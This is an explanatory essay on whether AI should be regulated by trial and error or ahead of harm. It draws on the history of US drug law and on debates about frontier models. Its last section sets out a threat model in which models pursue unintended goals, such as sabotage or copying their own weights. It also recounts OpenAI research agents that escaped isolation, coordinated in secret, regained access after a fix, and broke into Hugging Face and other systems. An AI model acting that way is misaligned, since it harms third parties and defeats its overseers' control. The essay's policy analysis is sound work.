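# Trial-and-Error and Anticipatory Regulation When a Technology Can Do Harm Before Release

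## The usual order of technology policy and its alternative

Trial-and-error policymaking means letting a technology into use, watching for harm, and making or changing rules in response. Anticipatory regulation means imposing duties before anyone has observed harm, because there are reasons to expect it. Governments have mostly used trial and error. Cars, pesticides and medicines all came into wide use before most of the laws that now govern them. Policymakers now face a choice between the two approaches for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because such a model could do harm before its developer releases it.

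### How American drug law came to require tests before sale

American drug law went through the cycle of use, harm and legislation twice within twenty-five years.

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned misbranded and adulterated medicines from interstate commerce, but manufacturers did not have to test new medicines before selling them. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the 1906 Act, "a policing organization, acting after the event". Cavers was a law professor who had helped to draft a replacement for the Act, and he admitted his bias. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the replacement in June 1933, and it spent five years in Congress. Much of the food, drug and cosmetics trade fought it. Newspapers hardly reported it, largely because they feared losing advertising revenue, according to Cavers.

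The reformers had evidence of harm. The FDA assembled an exhibition of products that the 1906 Act left on sale, which a reporter named the American Chamber of Horrors. According to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, the exhibits included an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman and a tonic containing radium. Congress still passed nothing. So "watch for harm, then legislate" is incomplete, because somebody must also be shocked enough to overcome the opposition.

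In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the firm's chief chemist found the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The firm's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the first of 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" went out in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The FDA heard three days later and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace bottles through order slips and prescriptions. With help from state and local officials, they recovered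 all but about six of the 240 gallons.

Those six gallons killed more than a hundred people, many of them children with sore throats. FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law* gives 107 deaths, and a medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, gives 105. Cavers, writing a year after the event, could say only that at least 73 people had died, and perhaps more than 90.

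The FDA had only a narrow legal ground for seizing the drug. An "elixir" is a solution in alcohol, and this one contained no alcohol, so Massengill had misbranded it. Ballentine points out that if the firm had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have brought a charge.

Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the pending bills. The bills would have given the FDA a sounder reason to seize the drug, but only after it went on sale. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore introduced bills with a new requirement, that drugs be checked before sale. Congress included it in the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938.

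In section 505 of the Act, the U.S. Congress barred anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce until an application for it had taken effect. The applicant had to submit full reports of the drug's safety tests, along with its composition, manufacturing methods and proposed labels. The Secretary of Agriculture, to whom the FDA then answered, had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or showed that the drug was unsafe. The most important change was that he also had to refuse if he had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe, so a lack of evidence now kept a drug off the market.

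However, the application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day if the Secretary did nothing. He could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day. The FDA's history describes this arrangement as pre-market approval, which is a little generous, because a drug could go on sale before officials had finished reviewing its application.

Thalidomide tested the new arrangement. Doctors abroad were giving this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it was already on sale in dozens of countries when an American company applied to market it as Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA as a medical officer in 1960. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that she refused it, despite constant pressure from the company, because the evidence of safety was poor. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects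 in newborns, and thousands of children turned out to be affected. The 1938 rule allowed Kelsey to refuse the application because the company had not shown the drug to be safe, even though she had not foreseen that particular injury.

The rule had a gap, though. Congress had exempted drugs intended solely for investigation by qualified experts, and the manufacturer distributed thalidomide widely while its application was pending. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, over 1,200 doctors gave more than 2.5 million tablets to about 20,000 patients in clinical trials. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and seventeen of these later reported deformed infants, although the drug was not on sale in the United States. The FDA had not known of the distribution, according to its *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

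Congress again had a bill already before it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mostly about drug prices and advertising, and the news about thalidomide gave him the votes for a bill with new safety provisions. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a new drug could no longer go on sale just because the government had not objected. The government had to approve it first, and officials had 180 days to do so or offer the applicant a hearing. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, by "adequate and well-controlled investigations". After approval, they had to keep records of what happened to patients and report them. The government could suspend approval at once if a drug posed an imminent hazard. Congress also tightened the conditions for trials on human beings, which are discussed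 further under what a developer must show.

The new standard also applied to drugs already on sale. In 1966 the FDA engaged the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether some 4,000 drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone were effective.

### The range between waiting and anticipating

The terms "trial and error" and "anticipation" can describe either how a government comes to make a rule or when the rule takes effect for a given product. In the second sense, it is roughly right to класs the 1906 Act as trial and error and the later laws as anticipation. But Congress arrived at the later laws by trial and error, through two disasters, which shows that a country with strict checks before sale may have adopted them only after people died for lack of them.

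The two approaches are better understood as the ends of a range. Near one end, anybody may sell anything, and officials step in when people fall ill. At the other end, officials act before any product of the kind has hurt anyone, based only on an argument that it could, and perhaps on the worst case that argument allows.

Pre-market testing lies between trial and error and anticipatory regulation. The seller's duty begins before the product harms the public, but the verdict still depends on observing what the product does, on a small scale where failure does less harm. Ballentine notes that a few simple tests on animals would have shown that the elixir was lethal. Such tests can only reveal what happens under the conditions that somebody thought to try.

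In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had handled five kinds of risk, including toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering research. They found a fairly sensible mixture of some protection against the worst outcomes, some deliberate caution, and a good deal of testing to avoid learning everything from experience, though they had expected to find that regulators had done badly. They argued that trial and error is still useful on complex questions, because uncertainty at the start is usually so great that mistakes are inevitable, and people improve their decisions by noticing the mistakes. Trial and error works badly when a mistake is vast, irreversible or slow to appear. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took some twenty-five years to accumulate. A regulator therefore first has to decide whether a technology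 could lead to mistakes of this kind.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulating early is difficult even when waiting is dangerous. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, gave the classic account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time people know them.

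*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains why rules lag behind technology. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as firms build it into widely sold products and people arrange their lives around it. By then, a group has formed with an interest in keeping things as they are. The article gives the example of cars, since millions of polluting ones were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

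In this argument, wide use of a technology both shows people what it does and creates interests that resist control. The dilemma is hard to escape because a regulator cannot gain the knowledge without also facing the resistance.

But the link is looser than Collingridge's formula suggests. The article notes that a new technology can carry a familiar danger, in which case the knowledge is available from the start. The elixir was a new product, but medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could destroy the kidneys, and nobody at Massengill had checked. Thalidomide fits the dilemma better, but even there Kelsey got around the first half by treating the lack of knowledge as a reason to refuse approval.

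Collingridge wanted new technologies to stay flexible and easy to correct, and to be introduced in steps small enough for people to learn from. He did not think his dilemma justified banning them. His advice and the dilemma both assume that people know little about a technology's effects early on, but that this period is fairly safe. If effects appear through wide use, little can go badly wrong while a technology is still in its maker's hands. This is a reasonable assumption for most products. Whether it holds for frontier models depends on what happens at each stage of their development and use.

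### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or an instruction to another program. Training gives the model its abilities by setting these weights. First, the computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection. In later rounds, the model practises tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the computer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. During these rounds, the model may already be running code and using software tools, inside an environment that the developer has set up and intends to keep closed.

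Testing happens during and after training. Some tests measure how useful the model is. Others, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether it can do something that could cause grave harm, such as help to make a weapon. Testers often remove the safeguards that a customer would encounter, to find out the most that the model can do.

Internal use means that the developer's own staff use the model for real work, whether or not the public has access to it. They may have it write the company's software or help with research on the next model, which requires giving it access to real files and computers. Internal use involves no sale, and nobody outside the company needs to know about it.

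Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer (the term in European Union law is "placing on the market"). A developer may give a few chosen customers access, or open the model to the public through a website while keeping the weights on its own machines. It may also publish the weights for anyone to copy, after which it cannot withdraw them.

After release, the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools, or loosens a safeguard that annoyed customers, so the service may behave differently within months under the same name. A drug, by contrast, has a composition that the manufacturer can write down and an inspector can check.

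The stages overlap in practice. Staff may use an early version while a later one is still in training, and a developer can release a model to some customers before its own testers finish.

### Why rules attach to release

A trigger is the fact that brings a developer or a model under a duty. The duties in a release-triggered rule begin only at release. The 1938 Act worked the same way, because its central duty applied to whoever introduced a new drug into interstate commerce.

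There are good reasons to regulate a product at release. The product is finished, so an official can sample it and compare it with its description. There is also a seller, whose name and address the 1938 Act required on the label, so officials know where to send a summons. The buyer is the person the law is meant to protect, and often the first to complain. Release also has a date, so an official can check whether the seller's application had taken effect by then. Before release, officials would have to enter workshops and judge unfinished products, many of which no one will ever sell. An untested drug also does very little harm until someone takes it, so a check at release catches nearly all of the danger.

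A frontier model can run programs and act on other computers while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house, so it may do serious harm before there is a product, seller, buyer or release date. Someone may also steal the weights before release, and the model would then be in use outside the company without the release that triggers regulatory duties.

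## Deciding whether trial and error is good enough

A frontier model's potential to do harm before release does not necessarily mean that governments should act before anyone gets hurt. Careful thinkers have defended trial and error even for dangerous technologies, and anyone who wants to abandon it should first know what it does well.

### The case for letting small errors happen

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a classic defence of trial and error in 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident seemed to refute his argument, made in an earlier article, that "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that his critics wanted trials guaranteed not to go wrong. He argued that people can never do anything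 new if they may act only when they know how things will turn out.

Wildavsky argued that people can't reliably predict the harms of a new activity. The possible harms vastly outnumber the actual ones, so ruling them all out in advance is extremely expensive, and people learn which dangers are real by trying things. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones get safer as their makers fix the faults that show up in use. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from and leave more faults uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived a demand for proof of safety.

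He also argued that heavy precaution can make disasters worse. Large organisations can afford it more easily than small ones, so the small ones drop out and society comes to depend on a few organisations that all respond to trouble in the same way. Foreseeable accidents become rarer, but an unforeseen one is more likely to be a catastrophe, because the uniform response is probably wrong and people have already spent the money that would have paid for recovery.

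Wildavsky defined resilience as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur, and contrasted it with anticipation. He wanted society to balance the two by guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he again accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually better.

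That exception follows from Wildavsky's own reasoning. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applied his book to AI. It drew on his claim that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks, and concluded that open-source models are essential to AI safety. But risk-taking by the parts keeps the whole stable only if the parts are small and separate. When one workshop's boiler explodes, other workshops can buy better boilers. If an error in one part can wreck the whole system, there may be nobody able to learn from it.

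Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written several books on the freedom to innovate, made the argument about AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He thinks that when nobody has proved anything either way, the law should generally let developers experiment, and critics should have to show that a risk justifies stopping them. He reasons that firms learn by making mistakes, improving their designs and lowering their costs, and that a ban stops this process. The loss is easy to overlook because nobody can count the products that were never made. He adds that early rules can miss real dangers because some appear only in use.

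Thierer would rely mostly on existing remedies, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law, for the harms that do occur. He doubts that governments will correct early rules, citing a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that American agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations.

Thierer would still allow the strictest controls on harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons qualify. If a harm has to meet only one of these conditions, the exception covers even a car with bad brakes, but if it has to meet all of them, the exception leaves out a catastrophe with a one-in-twenty chance of happening. Lawsuits, which are among his preferred remedies, work only when the victim can trace the injury and the defendant can pay for it.

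The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give similar advice for different reasons. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes society only as people and firms work out how to use it. They say that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also say that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

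Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make society more resilient, which takes a good deal of work before any harm occurs. They want governments to fund research on risks, set up early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, and encourage software developers to use AI to defend against attackers. They expect these measures to help however AI develops. They also favour wide access to AI through open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore recommend that governments pursue wide access cautiously and be ready to change course.

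They oppose most policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it. The technical knowledge is already widespread and costs are falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. If everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw can also affect everything built on them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, one essay critical of their view, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. A narrower problem is that slow adoption gives people time to respond only to harms that come through adoption. A model that escapes from a test or is stolen can do harm before anyone outside the company has adopted it. Resilience is also harder, because defenders cannot use an unreleased model to find their own weaknesses unless the developer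 shares it.

### When people learn too late or pay too much

Morone and Woodhouse identified four features of environmental risks that make trial and error hard to use. Mistakes may be vast, irreversible or slow to appear, and there may be too many possible hazards for anyone to watch, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

Trial and error can work despite these features. Pesticides have several of them, and Morone and Woodhouse were surprised by how well people had learned from mistakes in using pesticides. Soon after farmers began using arsenic and similar poisons in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom had finished.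 In late 1925, a British family fell ill from arsenic on American apples. The British government threatened to ban American produce, and the exporters reduced the arsenic residues. In both cases, somebody outside the pesticide business noticed the problem and had a reason to complain.

Morone and Woodhouse thought that most Americans in the 1980s were safer from pesticides than they had been a generation or two earlier. But the harm done in the meantime was substantial and perhaps partly irreversible, so they did not conclude that trial and error had worked well enough. Pesticides were also an easier case than chemicals in general, since they contained only about 600 chemicals.

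They concluded that trial and error works well when errors are mild enough to bear and people get clear information about them fairly quickly. When these conditions do not hold, they advise regulators to create them. The book describes five strategies for doing so:

1. Protect against the worst outcomes.
2. Err on the side of caution when the danger is uncertain.
3. Test for hazards instead of waiting for experience to reveal them.
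4. Set priorities among the hazards.
5. Learn from experience, and plan in advance how to do so.

Early nuclear regulators followed the first two. They assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes, and required a containment building that could withstand the worst accident they considered credible. As reactors grew, regulators could no longer be sure that containment would hold, so they put more effort into stopping small failures from melting the core. Testing was harder because a meltdown can take many courses. Someone could have melted a large reactor on purpose in a remote place, but one test would have shown only one course.

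If the problem is delay, it can help to try several approaches at once. During the Second World War, the managers of the Manhattan Project did not know which method of enriching uranium would work and had no time to try them one at a time, so they pursued several at once and adjusted as results came in.

Precaution takes time and effort, and it can be hard to tell whether it is working. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, manufacturers had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before producing a new chemical. Only about three in ten of the chemicals it processed went into commercial production, so agency staff spent much of their time on products that nobody sold. The agency rejected fewer than 0.4% outright. Morone and Woodhouse offer three explanations: manufacturers were holding back their riskier chemicals, new chemicals were less dangerous than officials had thought,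 or the agency was missing some of the dangerous ones. The rejection rate alone cannot show whether the rule was working or unnecessary.

### Knowing about a risk and being able to control it

Learning of an error quickly doesn't help if nobody can act on it. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson therefore considers knowledge and control separately. He found that both vary a great deal from case to case, whereas the Collingridge dilemma suggests that society has one only when it lacks the other.

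People have managed some risks well despite understanding them poorly. Serious failures in nuclear power and civil aviation have complicated causes and happen too rarely for most operators to learn from them directly. But technically competent organisations run these systems, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle.

Scientific research was a more extreme case. Parson looked at three occasions when experts worried that research might cause a catastrophe: early work on recombinant DNA, experiments to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals, and new particle colliders. Knowledge was very weak, and the experts could not even agree on whether the risks deserved serious attention. But control was strong. Governments paid for much of the research, so they could attach conditions to the money or halt the work, and privately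 funded scientists tended to follow the public agencies' lead. The researchers also belonged to small, close networks and could argue about the risks in detail without much inflammatory rhetoric.

Parson is careful about calling these cases successes. The recombinant DNA and collider research went ahead and nothing terrible happened, but he acknowledges that the assessments may have been largely ceremonial and that humanity may simply have been lucky.

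Private, competing AI laboratories are subject to only some of this control. A company that pays for its own research has no public grant to lose. Without a law, a moratorium depends on rivals agreeing to stop, and each could gain by continuing while the others wait. The community of frontier developers is small, but they keep much of their work secret from one another, so a researcher who suspects a danger in a rival's model may not have the facts to argue about it.

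In other ways the laboratories are more like nuclear operators. There are few frontier developers, they are technically competent, and they need large computing facilities that are hard to hide. A government could take advantage of these facts to build strong controls, but it would have to do so deliberately and without the broad agreement that supports nuclear safety.

Parson also lists AI among technologies that are hard to regulate because one name covers many different activities. A rule for "AI" may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A rule for models that can break into computer networks is more likely to cover the right activity, if someone can test for that ability.

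The ability to control a technology also takes time to build. *Radical Optionality*, which assumes a real possibility that AI will be as consequential as the industrial revolution within ten years, argues that the necessary institutions will take years to create, so society cannot wait until the technology exists to start creating them. A government that prefers trial and error has the same problem, because whoever is to correct an error needs staff, expertise and legal powers before the error appears.

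### Five questions and two cases

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a particular use of a technology:

1. How much harm could one error do before someone stopped it?
2. Could people repair the harm afterwards?
3. How soon would someone outside the company notice the error, and could they trace its cause?
4. Are there few enough possible hazards for officials to watch?
5. Once officials understood the problem, could they make the developer change course?

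If the answers are reassuring, trial and error is probably good enough. A bad answer about the size of the harm or whether it can be repaired matters more than the others, since it may mean that nobody gets a second try. Testing or containment may change a bad answer.

Trial and error was good enough for Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft announced in February 2023 to help people browse the web. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that it sometimes took on angsty and aggressive personas and even threatened users. These errors were alarming but small, because the program could not directly hurt anybody. Users noticed the problem, and Microsoft could fix it because it ran the service.

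Trial and error could still have worked better. Microsoft corrected its error, but Casper and colleagues point out that it never published a report on what had gone wrong, which would have helped other researchers avoid the same mistake.

Some chatbot faults are harder to see. Casper and colleagues note that a model trained not to make openly prejudiced statements will still associate different groups of people with different words and ideas. Such a fault may affect millions of people slightly, and no single user has enough information to complain, so officials would need to look for it systematically. Officials can accept trial and error for chatbots and still act on known harms. According to a review of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of current AI, such as deepfakes.

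Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and use them to break into computers with little human help. Staff are still testing it, and some already use it for their own work.

One error could do a lot of harm, because thousands of organisations may run the same flawed software. Victims could restore damaged files from backups, but nobody can take back stolen secrets or stolen model weights. Outsiders might notice an intrusion quickly without knowing that an AI model was responsible. The developer would know more but have a strong reason to keep it private. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the Institute for Law & AI warned in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that similar incidents could go unreported even under European rules.

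Few companies have such a model, so in one sense the number of hazards is manageable. But officials could not follow everything the model does, particularly if many copies run at once. The developer can switch the model off while it runs on the company's machines. Officials can intervene only if they know about it and have the legal power to act, and neither they nor the developer can switch off a stolen copy.

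Ordinary trial and error is not good enough for this model, but that does not mean no one should build it. Following Morone and Woodhouse, the developer should first make errors less harmful by testing the model on simulated networks, keeping it off the internet, and protecting the weights against theft. Because the model may still get out of the test environment, the developer should also have a way to limit the damage. The developer can then learn by trial and error within those limits and loosen them as evidence accumulates.

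Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers. If they are right, keeping a model with this ability locked up leaves flaws unfixed that it could have found. This is a good reason to give trusted defenders early access, but a weaker one for relaxing precautions during testing, because defenders gain nothing from a model that escapes and need time to install a repair even after they learn of a flaw.

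### What a two-year delay means

The case for waiting also depends on how much the technology changes while lawmakers respond. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months.

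Suppose it takes 24 months to get from noticing a problem to having a rule in force. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) during the delay. A four-month doubling time gives six doublings, or 64-fold growth, while a seven-month doubling time gives about 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold growth. If a model could manage one-hour tasks when lawmakers began, its successors would manage tasks of about eight working days at the faster rate and about eleven hours at the slower one. To keep the growth to fourfold, lawmakers would have to finish within eight months at the faster rate or fourteen at the slower.

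The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's own figure for the period since 2024 was 89 days, which would give a roughly 290-fold rise over two years. That number deserves little weight, because METR later corrected its values for recent models down by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last another two years.

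Task length also doesn't measure danger. A large accounting program takes a long time to build and is harmless, but one short command can delete a hospital's records. The harm a model does depends on what it can access, the safeguards around it, who uses it, and how well the potential victims have prepared. Danger may also increase suddenly as models improve. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in an attack may be of little use to an attacker who cannot do the tenth, until a small improvement makes the whole attack possible.

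The calculation shows that the models in use when a rule takes effect may be very different from the ones we have evidence about today. It does not show that danger will grow 64-fold. The difference is a problem both for people who want to wait and for people who want to write detailed technical rules now, since those rules would go out of date just as quickly.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

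In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Also that year, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued more carefully that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

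Casper and colleagues reply that this standard would lead governments to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Researchers study what they can measure in a laboratory, which leaves out many social effects that are hard to measure that way. A good record can also mislead people about disasters that have not happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

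They also distrust the industry's role in producing the evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and technology companies fund much of the research on AI. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. This is a reason to check the researchers' argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

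A stronger point is that developers have a reason not to document risks unless the law requires it. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about recording dangers, because an engineer's warning can turn up in court. A government that waits for developers to produce the evidence may therefore wait a long time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that ignorance can justify delaying a substantive rule but is a reason to pass process rules now, because process rules produce the missing information. They consider the burden of accidentally making a company do some extra paperwork negligible compared with the risks.

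That is plausible for registration but less so for an outside assessment, which could delay a developer for months if it had to wait for the result before continuing. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government licensing of models could end up protecting established companies from newcomers. A process rule that a developer must satisfy before proceeding can work much like a licence, so it is not necessarily a light burden.

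The two sides still agree on a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend what they call "evidence-seeking policies" and support incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems. The remaining dispute is whether governments may stop a developer from doing something before it has caused harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this question in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to a critic who wants restrictions on what companies can release. Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to such interventions: they act on anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

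These objections are weaker for the unreleased cyber model. The developer runs the model itself, so a restriction would fall on the party responsible, and a legislature could impose it by ordinary law. Officials could rely on test results rather than guess the probability of a worldwide catastrophe. They could check whether the model broke into realistic test systems, whether it stayed inside its test environment, and whether outside experts managed to steal the weights. The results would be evidence of danger before anyone was hurt. Tests can miss things, but a rule that required victims before officials could act on them would ignore the best information available.

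A government should decide how much evidence to require for a rule by comparing the harm a mistaken rule would do with the harm a mistaken delay would do. Requiring a developer to keep a model isolated during a hacking test is a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless, so one worrying test result may be enough. Banning a whole class of models could deprive people of large benefits for years, so a government should have much better evidence before doing that.

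Early rules can also aim at the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. They conclude that governments should act now and revise their rules as they learn, though they admit that rules tend to persist. The example also suggests that the safest rules to adopt early are those that help regulators find the real dangers, such as a duty to report every serious accident. Those reports would have drawn attention to the boilers, while a speed limit would have addressed a suffocation risk that did not exist.

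## How harm can come before release

An unreleased model that can break into computers is no longer hypothetical. Between April and July 2026, models that American developers were testing got into the systems of several other organisations. METR had explained why a model could do harm before release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025.

### Theft, misuse and unintended goals

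METR was criticising the safety policies that developers had written for themselves, many of which concentrated on tests before public release. Such tests make sense for a car or a toy, because the customer is the person most at risk. A powerful model can also endanger people who have never used it, and METR describes three ways this could happen:

- Someone steals the model's weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do harm.
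- Employees secretly misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade people to help it.

These dangers begin at different stages. A model with unintended goals can do harm during training, once it is running code and using tools. Employees can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, which for the staff who test it may be before anyone uses it for ordinary work.

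Theft becomes possible once training has produced weights worth stealing. METR points out that a company can stop outsiders from misusing a model by withdrawing it from the public, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company keeps a copy, even if nobody is training or running the model.

It is unclear whether unreleased models are more likely to be stolen than released ones. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a country trying to match the best American developers would have to steal their models before release or remain months behind. But Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Both could be right, because a thief has more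 reason to want an unreleased model but may have fewer chances to take it.

The breaches that AI Frontiers lists are less serious than the theft METR has in mind. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into the databases of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and that July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI. None of these accounts describes the theft of a frontier model's weights.

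Delaney and colleagues note that some employees may use versions of a model that lack the safety filters customers get. An insider may therefore be able to do more harm with a model than a member of the public could, even after release.

In all the 2026 incidents described below, models did things their developers did not intend. These incidents provide little evidence about theft or malicious employees, so the case for guarding against those two dangers still rests mainly on argument.

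### Six weeks of internal use at Anthropic

A dangerous model can be in use for weeks before its developer announces it. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The model is not known to have harmed anyone before its release.

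Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The company reasoned that if anyone could use it, attacks on major operating systems and web browsers would increase. For six weeks, Anthropic's staff had access to a model that the company would soon judge too dangerous for general sale.

Developers have kept other models in-house for longer before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI may have been testing it for longer. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because rivals could use them too.

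AI Frontiers points out that a period of internal use can also make the public safer if the developer lets security firms use the model to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions on a computer. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training as agents several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were supposed to work without contacting each other or the internet. On 12 May one of them left a note for others on an internal system, and on 26 May one reached the internet.

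An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not realise what it meant. By 4 July the agents' activity had taken the internal system down. OpenAI's security team repaired it and tightened access, and the company resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and their way of exchanging messages.

In these tests, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents began to look for solutions on outside services. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident independently with Redwood Research, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents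 had joined the attack.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also got into a customer's application on another platform, Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They continued the attack because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

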